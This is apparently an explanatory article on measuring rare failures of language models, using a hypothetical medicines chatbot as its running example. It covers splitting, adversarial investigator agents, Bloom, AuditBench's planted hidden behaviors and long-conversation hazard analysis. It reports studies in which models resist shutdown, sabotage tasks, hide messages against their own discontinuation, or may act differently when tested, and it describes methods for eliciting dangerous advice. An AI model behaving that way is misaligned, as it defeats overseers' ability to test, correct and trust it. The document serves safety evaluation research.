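*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare failure rates by copying partly written answers, using a technique that physicists devised in 1996 to simulate proteins. Suppose a tester starts 100 answers to one question, each representing 1% of the probability. After 20 tokens, 98 are refusals and two have begun to comply. The tester continues 50 copies from each group. The 50 complying copies together still represent 2% of the probability, so each represents 0.04%, while each refusing copy represents 1.96%. The copies then develop differently because the model picks later tokens at random. If five of the complying copies end in dangerous advice and none of the refusals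 do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.04%, or 0.2%. At that rate, 100 ordinary samples would have an 82% chance of containing no failures.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the partial answers, but the grouping determines how much the estimate varies from run to run. They tested different groupings on a very small model that writes children's stories, using an opening that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Random grouping needed more than five times as many samples as direct sampling to reach the same precision. Grouping by a toxicity score needed 2.6 times as many, probably because a story that will turn toxic doesn't look toxic in its first few words. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by the toxicity score later, and needed slightly under half as many samples as direct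 sampling.

Liu and colleagues also ran Angell's method on this task. Its average estimate differed from the reference rate by 35%, compared with 1% to 4% for the best versions of their own method. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the reference rate came from only about 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576. That count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 21 per million, and both methods' averages fall inside that range. The variation between runs is better evidence. By that measure, Angell's method needed about 1.6 times as many samples as direct sampling on this task, whereas Angell's own paper reported a 10- to 20-fold saving. How much either method saves depends on the model and the task.

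If the definition of a failure changes, a tester can regrade the weighted samples, because they come from the original model. After a run with another story opening, Liu and colleagues relaxed the toxicity threshold. Estimates from the versions that used internal activity stayed within about 2% of the new reference rate. The estimate from Angell's method was 58% too low because its unsafe model was built around the old definition.

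Splitting can also work on a model's internal activity alone. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use the fact that a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six successive one-in-ten events. They study a simple failure, in which the model's most likely next token is one particular token. They record the internal activity that random inputs produce and measure how far this target token is behind the leading one. They discard the recordings where it is furthest behind, copy the rest, and make small random changes that keep each copy within the current cutoff. Then they tighten the cutoff and repeat until the target token leads. They estimate the failure's probability by multiplying the shares of recordings that survive each cutoff.

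The researchers tested this on models with one to four layers, for events with probabilities from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They used reference rates from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Older methods that search the inputs themselves often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events, because they found no input that triggered the event. Estimating from the model's internal activity largely avoided this problem. An older method of this type tended to overestimate and scored better when the researchers penalized underestimates heavily, so a regulator might prefer it.

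The approach's estimate could include failures that can never happen, because some internal states may not correspond to any text a user could type. Parulekar and Liu present their method as a diagnostic and say it doesn't certify safety. Nobody has shown that it works on a model of commercial size.

### Black-box methods

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to whole prompts, so the tester only needs to send text and read the reply. Its method, RareTrap, turns a list of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small open model. The tester sends 1,000 such prompts, keeps the 10% with the most severe responses, and slightly changes the numbers behind those prompts to produce new ones. Each round raises the severity that a response must reach.

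The failures in the study were responses of at least 20,000 tokens and, for open models, responses that repeated themselves endlessly. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on high reasoning effort, the 10% of first-round prompts with the longest responses produced at least 878 tokens. The next two rounds raised this threshold to 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and in the final set 33.5% of responses reached 20,000. The estimated failure rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts, and sampling that many directly would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its failures, the model used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

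Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that these rates don't measure behavior in ordinary use, because the prompts are jumbles of tokens. Changing the small model that supplies the vocabulary can also change the estimate a lot. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of endless repetition was 5% with one vocabulary and 0.09% with another. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the margin of error each time, but the researchers don't claim accuracy for much rarer events.

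Applying this to the medicines chatbot would require realistic prompts and a severity score. Length is an ideal score because it shows that a 5,000-token response is closer to 20,000 tokens than a shorter one is. For medical advice, a grader would have to rank safe answers by how close they came to being dangerous, and that ranking would have to predict which changes to the question lead to more dangerous answers.

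Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, start from the observation that failures cluster. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. They replaced the names and numbers in school math problems with blanks, then filled in the blanks to generate about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The other two models they tested had similar weak spots.

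The method starts by filling in the blanks with random values. After each round, it shifts the odds toward the values that appeared in failures, and after ten rounds it uses importance sampling to correct for the shift. The weights depend only on how often the tester chose each value, so the tester doesn't need the model's token probabilities. In the best case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the method reduced the number of test questions by a factor of 156.

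Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong, and the headline saving came from a case with 16 answers per question. Taking the most common answer removes the random errors and leaves the systematic ones, which are easier to target. With four answers per question on the same problem, the saving was only about 6%. Someone asking the medicines chatbot a question gets a single answer, so a tester should expect less than the headline saving. Most of the savings in the paper were between 1.2-fold and 17-fold.

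The method also fell short of five nines in practice. Most of the failure rates it measured were 1 in 10,000 or higher. Where a million questions produced no failures, the researchers could only give an upper bound of about 1 in 190,000. Still, they could distinguish models that an ordinary test would have rated as equally good. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time.

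### What a tester needs to run each method

| Method | What it requires | Possible with black-box access? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting from the ten worst questions | Many answers per question, or token probabilities for a chosen answer | Yes, but expensive |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | The model's weights | No |
| Splitting partial answers | A way to make the model continue a partial answer, and preferably its internal activity | Only if the interface accepts the start of an answer |
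| Splitting internal activity | The model's weights | No |
| Splitting prompts | A severity score and a realistic source of prompts | Yes |
| Learning where failures cluster | Questions with blanks to fill in, and a reliable way to check answers | Yes |

An ordinary chat window provides neither token probabilities nor control over partial answers. Developer interfaces vary, and the vendor decides who gets more access. An outsider who can't see the model's internal activity could split partial answers using only a harm score, but this did worse than direct sampling in the story experiment.

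Testing only a model's weights also has a drawback, because it leaves out the rest of the product. When Eshra and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, which a test of the weights alone would have missed.

### A failure with a single trigger

All these methods work best when warning signs precede failures. Forecasting assumes the worst questions in a small test belong to the same tail of the distribution as the worst in a large deployment. Splitting assumes an input or partial answer on its way to failure already looks worse than the others.

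Suppose one street name for a drug appears in 1 in 20,000 conversations and makes the medicines chatbot fail almost every time, while similar names cause no trouble. A random test of 1,000 questions has only a 5% chance of including that name. If it doesn't, the ten highest scores all come from other questions. With the scores from the earlier example, the forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 20,000 questions would be about 1 in 1,000, when the true figure is close to 100%. The forecast would be wrong even if the ten scores lay on a perfect line.

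The other methods don't do much better. Importance sampling and splitting of partial answers cover only the questions the tester asks, so they can't detect a problem with the street name unless a question includes it. Splitting prompts can't guide the search toward that name, because questions with similar names get perfectly safe answers. Splitting internal activity might reach a state that leads to dangerous advice, but the tester wouldn't know which words produce it or how often people use them.

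The evidence is mixed on how common such triggers are. Anthropic found that many, but not all, of its tails were roughly straight. The fraction 2/7 in the juggling problem behaved much like the street name, and plain rewordings in Angell and colleagues' experiments changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. These jumps suggest that a search that moves in small steps from one wording to the next could easily miss a bad wording. The tail could still be regular, since forecasting only requires that bad wordings become rarer at a steady pace, wherever they are.

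Kim and colleagues' approach works best here, provided the tester has thought of the trigger. Suppose the tester lists 300 names for drugs, including the street name, and uses each equally often. The street name appears in 1 in 300 test questions instead of 1 in 20,000, and a test of 1,000 questions has a 96% chance of including it. To correct for this oversampling, each failure gets a weight of 300/20,000, or 0.015. Three failures in 1,000 questions would give an estimate of 1 in 22,000, close to the true rate. An outsider would have to estimate how often real users say the name, but would probably learn within 1,000 questions that it triggers failures.

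If the failure also requires a particular second drug from a list of the same length, only 1 in 90,000 test questions contains the pair, and 1,000 questions have about a 1% chance of including it. The method can't use the results until they include a failure. A trigger that isn't on the tester's list is never tested, so finding it takes a deliberate search for inputs that make the chatbot fail.

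## Searching for failures on purpose

A tester who holds random conversations with the medicines chatbot will probably never use the one street name that makes it fail, but someone trying to get dangerous advice out of it might find that name within an hour. Looking for failures on purpose is called adversarial search, and testers often use another AI model to do it. A search can show that the chatbot still fails, but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because the searcher picks inputs likely to produce dangerous advice, however rarely ordinary users would type them.

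### Driving lessons and driving tests

Software engineers make the same distinction between debug testing and acceptance testing. In debug testing, Zhao explains, they favor hard or suspicious cases, because each failure helps them find and remove a fault. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if people were already using it and ask whether the results support a stated claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares this to learning to drive, where an instructor makes the learner repeat the maneuvers that go badly, while an examiner watches a drive meant to resemble ordinary traffic. The number of stalls in a lesson on hill starts is a poor estimate of how often the learner will stall on the way to work.

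The number of faults a search finds is also a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. By his arithmetic, removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. A vendor may therefore help its users less by patching 100 strange wordings than by patching one common phrase.

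One test can both find failures and estimate how often they occur in ordinary use if the tester uses importance sampling to correct for oversampling dangerous inputs. But that requires knowing how common each input is in ordinary use, and most searches find inputs whose frequency is unknown.

### How an automated investigator works

The tester first describes the target behavior. A language model called the investigator proposes an input, the chatbot answers, and a grader scores how fully the answer shows the behavior. The investigator can use the score to revise its next attempt, or the tester can use it to train the investigator to propose high-scoring inputs more often.

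*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a search for unintended harmful actions by AI agents that operate a computer, starting from harmless tasks and using feedback to revise each attempt. Between 69% and 86% of its successes needed at least one revision, so a tester who stopped after the first try would have missed most of them.

Training an investigator, as opposed to only letting it revise, goes back to Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their main target was a small open model, Llama-3.1 8B, and they trained the investigator in three stages:

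1. They collected the target's answers to ordinary prompts and trained the investigator to work backward, guessing the prompt from the answer.
2. They gave it answers they wanted to elicit and had it propose several prompts for each. They then trained it to prefer the prompts that made the target more likely to give that answer.
3. They repeated the second stage, penalizing prompts like those from earlier rounds.

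Without the third stage, the investigator tended to settle on a single trick, which was to ask the target to repeat the text. That scores well and reveals very little about the target. The full objective therefore has three terms:

objective = average of ln p(answer | prompt) + β₁ × variety of the prompts − β₂ × unnaturalness of the prompts

Here p is the probability that the target model gives the answer, and a prompt is unnatural if the target model assigns it low probability as text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator proposes each prompt with the probability, under the target model, that it came before that answer. Its choice of prompts therefore depends on what someone would plausibly have typed as well as on how effective each prompt is.

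For behaviors that have no fixed wording, the investigator first proposes an answer that would fit a written description, then a prompt to produce that answer. On part of AdvBench, Li and colleagues report success rates of 100% against the small model and 98% against the larger Llama-3.3 70B. They also induced false statements 85% of the time. These target models are far behind today's products, and the investigator handled only single prompts, with no follow-up messages.

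### The propensity bound

Training on the score doesn't work when failures are rare. Suppose one wording of a question gets dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers and another gets it once in a million. An investigator that tries each wording 100 times will almost certainly get only safe answers, so it can't learn that the first wording is 100 times as effective.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, developed the propensity bound to deal with this. Schwettmann, in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the lab's work, explains that the method samples answers from a separate proposal model, which shows the behavior more readily. As Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, describe it, the investigator's reward then depends on how likely each answer would have been from the original model compared with the proposal model. In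 the simplest case, where every answer from the proposal model is a failure, the bound is:

ln(elicitation probability) ≥ average of [ln p(answer) − ln q(answer)]

Here p is the probability that the original model gives exactly that answer, q is the probability that the proposal model gives it, and the average is over the proposal model's answers. The inequality holds because the average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average. When answers can show the behavior to different degrees, the logarithm of the grader's score also goes inside the brackets.

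Suppose a question to the medicines chatbot has two possible dangerous answers, with probabilities of 0.008% and 0.002%, so the true elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. A proposal model that gives each answer half the time yields a lower bound of 0.8 in 10,000. A proposal model that gives them in the same four-to-one ratio as the chatbot yields exactly 1 in 10,000. If the proposal model gives the likelier answer only 1% of the time, the bound drops to about 0.2 in 10,000, which is still correct but less useful.

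Averaging logarithms reduces the effect of the huge weights that can distort importance sampling, but the result is usually too low. That is acceptable because an investigator mainly has to determine which of two wordings is better.

Transluce used the method on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. According to *Transluce*, a profile on the careers site of the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown, Transluce found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. Outsiders can't run this search on most commercial chatbots, because computing p requires the model's weights or token probabilities.

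The bound also doesn't measure how often people send the prompts that the investigator finds. Schwettmann acknowledges that these techniques don't show how likely the situations are in real use, and suggests measuring that with real user data or realistic simulated users.

### Searches also find the grader's mistakes

An investigator that improves by raising its score will exploit anything that raises it, including the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flags one kind of harmless answer, the error may have little effect on the results from a random sample, where such answers are rare, but a search will steer toward them.

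*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's paper cataloging strange behavior in six open models, reports that the first grader for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The researchers had people review what the search turned up and revised the grading rules until the grader's labels consistently matched the human ones.

The catalog contains more than 1,300 patterns of behavior. After finding each one, Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new answers to the same prompts to estimate how often the behavior occurred. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of answers and others in almost all of them. Using new answers keeps luck in the original discovery from skewing the estimates, but the rates apply only to those prompts.

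### Bloom

Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool from December 2025, is halfway between searching and sampling. The tester describes a behavior, and a model analyzes it and then invents scenarios likely to bring it out. Next, a model plays the user and any software tools in a conversation with the target. The conversation ends when the behavior appears or when it reaches a maximum length. Finally, a grader scores each conversation from 1 to 10.

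*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 leading models of the time for four behaviors: going along with delusions, sabotaging long tasks when instructed to, protecting themselves from shutdown or replacement, and favoring themselves in decisions. It ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, 19,200 in all, and reported the share that scored at least 7.

To check that Bloom detects what it should, the researchers used system prompts to give models ten odd habits and held 50 conversations with each model, with and without the instructions. Bloom told the two apart for nine habits. It did not for the tenth, self-promotion, but when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. They also scored 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of 11 graders, ranked the conversations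 much as the people did, with a correlation of 0.86, and the next best reached 0.75. Both graders had an advantage because the researchers had refined the grading instructions by studying those graders' mistakes.

These are good results for common behaviors. A model with a habit written into its system prompt will show it often, but 50 conversations provide almost no evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000. The result also depends on which model plays the user. For one habit, the instructed and ordinary models' scores differed by about six points with most of the models playing the user, but by only one point with GPT-5. A low score can therefore mean either that the target is safe or that the model playing the user is bad at eliciting the behavior.

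*BLOOM-WILT*, a project supervised by Edoardo Manino, strengthened Bloom's search in two ways. The investigator revises its strategy between rounds. The software also shifts the target's sampling toward words the target would choose if told to misbehave, while excluding words it would hardly ever use without that instruction. Across four small models and eight behaviors, the new version scored higher than the original in 30 of 32 combinations and changed which models looked safest.

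Much of that gain came from the tilting. In tests of whether one model would encourage self-harm, the average score was 51% with the best of several ordinary Bloom conversations, 66% with revised strategies alone, and 100% with revised strategies and tilting. The unmodified model could produce the tilted replies, but it isn't necessarily likely to. The least likely words in them had a probability of about 1.2%, and a reply that needed three such words would appear fewer than twice in a million tries. The method is therefore good for collecting examples that a vendor can study and train against, but the 100% score doesn't measure how often users would see such replies.

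### Would the search have found the failure?

A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would have found the failure had there been one. Researchers measure this by planting known behaviors in models and counting how many an investigator finds.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, did this on a large scale. They chose 14 behaviors, including flattery, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained each one into Llama 3.3 70B in two ways, once with example conversations and once with made-up documents describing the behavior. Then they used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in total.

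The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, wasn't told which behavior to look for. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unformatted text for the target to continue, in batches written by a helper model | 58.0% |
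| The target writing the user's next message, in batches | 53.2% |
| Replies that start with words the tester chose, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, Anthropic's tool for open-ended exploration | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, but an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. The helper model was essential because it supplied many varied prompts at once. The same techniques achieved nothing when the investigator had to write each prompt itself.

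Tools that read or change the model's internal activity were less useful. On average, five of them raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The rate stayed about the same on models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, two well-known ways to interpret that activity, gave little benefit on any kind of model. Some tools produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them alone, but the investigator didn't use the tools enough, couldn't separate the clues from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion.

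Success also depended on how the model had learned the behavior. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviors learned from documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have made the results look somewhat better.

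Checking a repair is easier than this test in one way, because the vendor has already named the behavior, but harder in another, because the failure is rare. The investigator found several of the planted behaviors just by chatting, since they showed up in ordinary replies. It would seldom see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations that way. A current investigator would probably find more, because the one in this test, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even for its time and investigators have improved since.

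### The value of an unsuccessful search

Kaur extends her formula for clean benchmark results to searches of any kind. Let q₁ be the probability that the search succeeds if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds if the model is acceptable. Each unsuccessful attempt then provides this much evidence that the model is acceptable:

evidence in bits = |log₂[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]|

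If a search succeeds against 90% of unrepaired models and 10% of repaired ones, an unsuccessful search cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Someone who gave the repair an even chance should now be 90% sure that it worked. This is 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. A fixed set of prompts would need to produce about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence when distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate.

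If a search succeeds equally often on repaired and unrepaired models, an unsuccessful attempt provides no evidence of a repair, however high the success rate. If it succeeds 90% of the time on an unrepaired model and 85% of the time on a repaired one, even five unsuccessful attempts provide only 2.92 bits of evidence that the model was repaired. The success rates that researchers usually highlight, such as the 100% reported by Li and colleagues, therefore don't show whether a search can distinguish a repaired model from an unrepaired one.

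An attempt here means a whole search. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has made one attempt. To make another, someone, preferably a different person, has to start again with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the formula by counting each message as an attempt.

Even separate searches can miss a behavior for the same reason. In AuditBench, ordinary chat revealed a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17. Petri's summaries revealed them in 37 and 41 runs, respectively. If a tool rarely detects the behavior in question, five unsuccessful searches with it are much weaker evidence of a fix than its average success rate suggests.

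To measure q₁, the tester needs a positive control, which is a model known to have the failure. For a repair claim, the old version is the obvious choice. Kaur writes that AI labs routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them. A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of q₁. If a search succeeds in nine out of ten runs against the old chatbot, the 95% confidence interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to almost 100%. At the low end, with q₀ still at 10%, an unsuccessful search provides only about 1 bit of evidence instead of 3.17.

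Measuring q₀ is harder, because the tester would need a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. This is most difficult when the vendor promises that failures will be rare rather than impossible. Suppose the investigator's questions are 100 times as likely as ordinary ones to get dangerous advice from either version of the medicines chatbot. In 50 independent conversations, the investigator would get dangerous advice at least once over 99% of the time from the old version, and about 39% of the time from a version that just meets the promised limit. An unsuccessful search would therefore be strong evidence for the repair (nearly 7 bits), while a successful one would be weak evidence against it (1.3 bits). With 500 conversations, the investigator would nearly always succeed against both versions, so a success would provide almost no evidence. A tester who wants to check a rate should therefore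 decide in advance how many conversations to run.

The formula also assumes that the search works as well on the new version as it did on the control. This may be false if the new version detects tests and behaves differently in them.

### Circular analysis

Searching can also distort a comparison between versions. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, examined what makes models act against people's wishes, for example by hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the model. Early tests usually produced no cases, so the researchers changed the scenarios until some appeared. They warn that this invites circular analysis, where researchers tune a test until it gives a result and then treat the result as a discovery.

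In one example, researchers threaten a model with shutdown in a scenario and keep adjusting the scenario until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, see less misbehavior and conclude that the model wants to preserve itself. But they had stopped adjusting at a version that happened to produce misbehavior, so almost any change would probably have reduced it.

A before-and-after test of a repair can go wrong in the same way. Wordings that an investigator found by searching the old medicines chatbot for failures are biased against that version, just as saved failures are. Rerunning the old version on those wordings corrects only for the part of the bias that is due to luck. The tester has to run a new search of the same length on each version and compare the results.

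Järviniemi and colleagues reduced the problem by testing each change to a scenario on randomly chosen models and random combinations of 12 conditions, such as a threat to the model or the date in the scenario. They then measured how each condition changed the odds of misbehavior across 11 scenarios, 23 models and more than 600,000 samples. Conditions that might give a model a strategic reason to misbehave explained about as much of the misbehavior as the other conditions did.

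Varying one condition at a time also helps testers interpret what they find. Järviniemi and colleagues note that a scenario built to make a model resist shutdown may reveal a drive for self-preservation, or may only show that a carefully built scenario can make the model do almost anything. A tester of the medicines chatbot could check whether the prompts that get dangerous advice also make it break unrelated rules. If they do, the prompts exploit a general weakness, and the result is poor evidence about the medical fix in particular.

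### Would anyone really type that?

Vendors often object that a search produces inputs no real user would send, and the developers of such tools partly agree. *BLOOM-WILT* acknowledges that its generated scenarios are sometimes contrived, and Anthropic describes failures from its experiments with AI agents as early warning signs rather than real-world incidents.

One reply is that a large product receives many strange messages. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* gives the example of a technique for getting around a model's training that fails thousands of times in testing but works after a million attempts in real use. This reply is convincing where people deliberately try to misuse the product, but less so for a long, odd prompt that nobody would write by accident.

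It is better to search for kinds of question than for exact wordings. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) used public records of real chats to train one model to propose categories of question and another to write realistic questions in each category. A category might be questions in Chinese about family roles. The researchers scored each category by how badly the target model's answers broke a rule, such as not being sexist, and filtered out questions that openly asked for bad behavior. They searched for the worst categories both by further training the model that proposes them and by repeatedly identifying what the questions that had drawn the worst answers so far had in common.

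Across seven models and 12 rules, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions. Some failures came from an unexpected combination of features. For example, one target was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a list in order. A fixed set of English prompts would have missed this failure.

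A category also lets a vendor estimate a failure rate from a search, since the vendor can count how many real conversations belong to it. Suppose the medicines chatbot gives dangerous advice in 30% of conversations that use slang for a sedative, and 1 in 2,000 conversations do so. That category alone produces 1.5 failures per 10,000 conversations, which breaks the vendor's promise even if the chatbot never fails anywhere else. A search that finds no such category doesn't show that the vendor has kept the promise, because the search may have missed one.

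Most of these searches also stop after a few messages. Li and colleagues used single prompts, as did the WeirdChat catalog, and the BLOOM-WILT conversations had three exchanges. The BLOOM-WILT summary suggests starting from real users' messages and extending the conversations to ten or more exchanges. Conversations of that length would still be far shorter than those in which some of the worst failures occur.

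## Failures that appear late in a conversation

Some of the best-documented harms from chatbots followed very long use. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking while using chatbots. The logs contain 390,447 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. If a tester ends every conversation after 20 turns (a turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply), a failure that takes 200 turns to develop will never appear, however many conversations the tester holds.

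### Hazard by turn

The hazard at a given turn is the probability that a failure occurs there if none has occurred before. If h₁ is the hazard at the first turn, h₂ the hazard at the second, and so on, then:

probability of no failure through turn t = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ)

Suppose the repaired medicines chatbot has a hazard of zero for the first 100 turns and 1 in 10,000 at every turn after that. A conversation of 300 turns has 200 risky turns, so the probability that it contains a failure is 1 − 0.9999^200, or about 2%. A conversation of 20 turns never fails, so a tester could run 30,000 of them without seeing a failure, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That bound is correct for 20-turn conversations but doesn't apply to longer ones. With 150 conversations of 300 turns, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

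The failure rate also depends heavily on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's 100,000 daily conversations last 300 turns and the rest last ten. The long ones produce about 20 failures a day, twice what the vendor promised. That is one failure in about 65,000 replies, one in 5,000 conversations, or one in 50 long conversations. The rate per reply is so low because most replies come early in a conversation, when this failure can't occur.

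Whether a vendor measures reliability per reply or per conversation matters even if the chance of a bad reply stays the same throughout a conversation. OpenAI's figure for long conversations could mean that each reply has a 95% chance of being good. If so, and if replies failed independently, fewer than 1% of 100-reply conversations would be free of bad replies.

The hazard changes over a conversation in different ways for different models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gave eight older models a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The models had to choose at each of 20 steps. Over 84,540 runs, they gave in about 17% of the time. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start. Llama 3.1 8B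 and Devstral Small had a second peak late in the run, which a shorter test would have missed. The task is artificial, but it shows that a low hazard early on doesn't guarantee a low hazard later.

Some failures develop over several turns. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that every reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows a user losing touch with reality. To calculate a hazard for such a failure, the tester needs a written criterion for when a conversation counts as a failure and a grader that reads everything up to that point.

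### Conversations that end early

Most real conversations end long before turn 300. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when patients leave a study early, counts each conversation only for as long as it lasted. The usual method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each turn where failures occur, the tester divides the number of failures by the number of conversations still running and subtracts the result from 1. Multiplying these figures up to a given turn gives the probability of getting through that turn without a failure. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses this method to track the first unsafe reply in dialogues of up to ten turns.

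Suppose a tester has records of 1,000 conversations:

- 600 end before turn 100 without a failure.
- Just after turn 100, 4 of the remaining 400 fail.
- Another 200 end before turn 200 without a failure.
- Just after turn 200, 4 of the remaining 196 fail.
- Of the last 192, 92 end early and 100 reach turn 300, all without a failure.

Dividing the 8 failures by 1,000 conversations gives 0.8%, which is too low for a 300-turn conversation because most of the 1,000 never reached the dangerous part. Excluding the conversations that ended early gives 8 out of 108, or 7.4%, which is too high. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − (1 − 4/400)(1 − 4/196), or about 3%.

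This estimate assumes that the conversations that ended early would have failed at the same rate per turn as the others if they had continued. The estimate is too low if users tend to leave when the chatbot starts behaving oddly, and too high for an average user in a long conversation if the people most at risk are also the ones who keep going. A tester who sets the length in advance avoids both problems but learns nothing about turns beyond that length.

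Long conversations can also mislead researchers about why failures happen. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) asked nine models 700 questions and challenged each correct answer up to eight times, for example by appealing to an expert or to popular opinion. Abrupt changes from one user message to the next sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer. More total change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard, which the researchers suggest may be a sign of adaptation. But a conversation can build up much change only if it has already gone several turns without a failure, so the lower hazard may just mean that the model was sure of those answers from the start.

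### Three ways to sample long conversations

A tester can have an AI model play the user, replay recorded conversations, or let the new model continue a recording.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Characteristic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | Every turn of every conversation, but no human time | Plausible messages from an invented person | The user is too cooperative, and results depend on the model that plays the user |
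| Replay test | One reply per test, plus the cost of reading the history | Real messages from a real user | The old model's replies stay in the history |
| Continued recording | Only the turns after the recording stops | A real beginning and a simulated end | Old replies affect the first new turns, and the simulated user affects the rest |

Simulated users are faster and cheaper than people. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes tests of customer service agents, reports that a batch of 100 conversations took under ten minutes. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes a test by Mpathic, a company that leading labs pay for advice, in which 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each. One of Mpathic's founders said that the quality of the chatbots' advice tends to fall in long conversations.

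A simulated user can also react to what the chatbot says. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), delusion-related language increased in the treatment group of simulated users as their conversations went on, while it stayed level or fell slightly in the control group. A replay can't show this kind of change, because the user's messages are fixed.

A weakness of testing with simulated users is that they are easier to deal with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and rarely frustrated or ambiguous, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately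 difficult ones. The agents also failed in different ways with simulated users than with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both studies used service tasks, so they don't show whether a simulated user stays believable for 300 turns.

In a replay test, the new model reads a recorded conversation up to some point and writes only the next reply. A tester can therefore examine turn 250 without generating the 249 turns before it. The tester can also give both versions of a chatbot the same history for a paired comparison. *SimulatorArena* (2025) notes that researchers tested dialogue systems this way before large language models existed, and that the method failed to capture how well a system handled a whole conversation.

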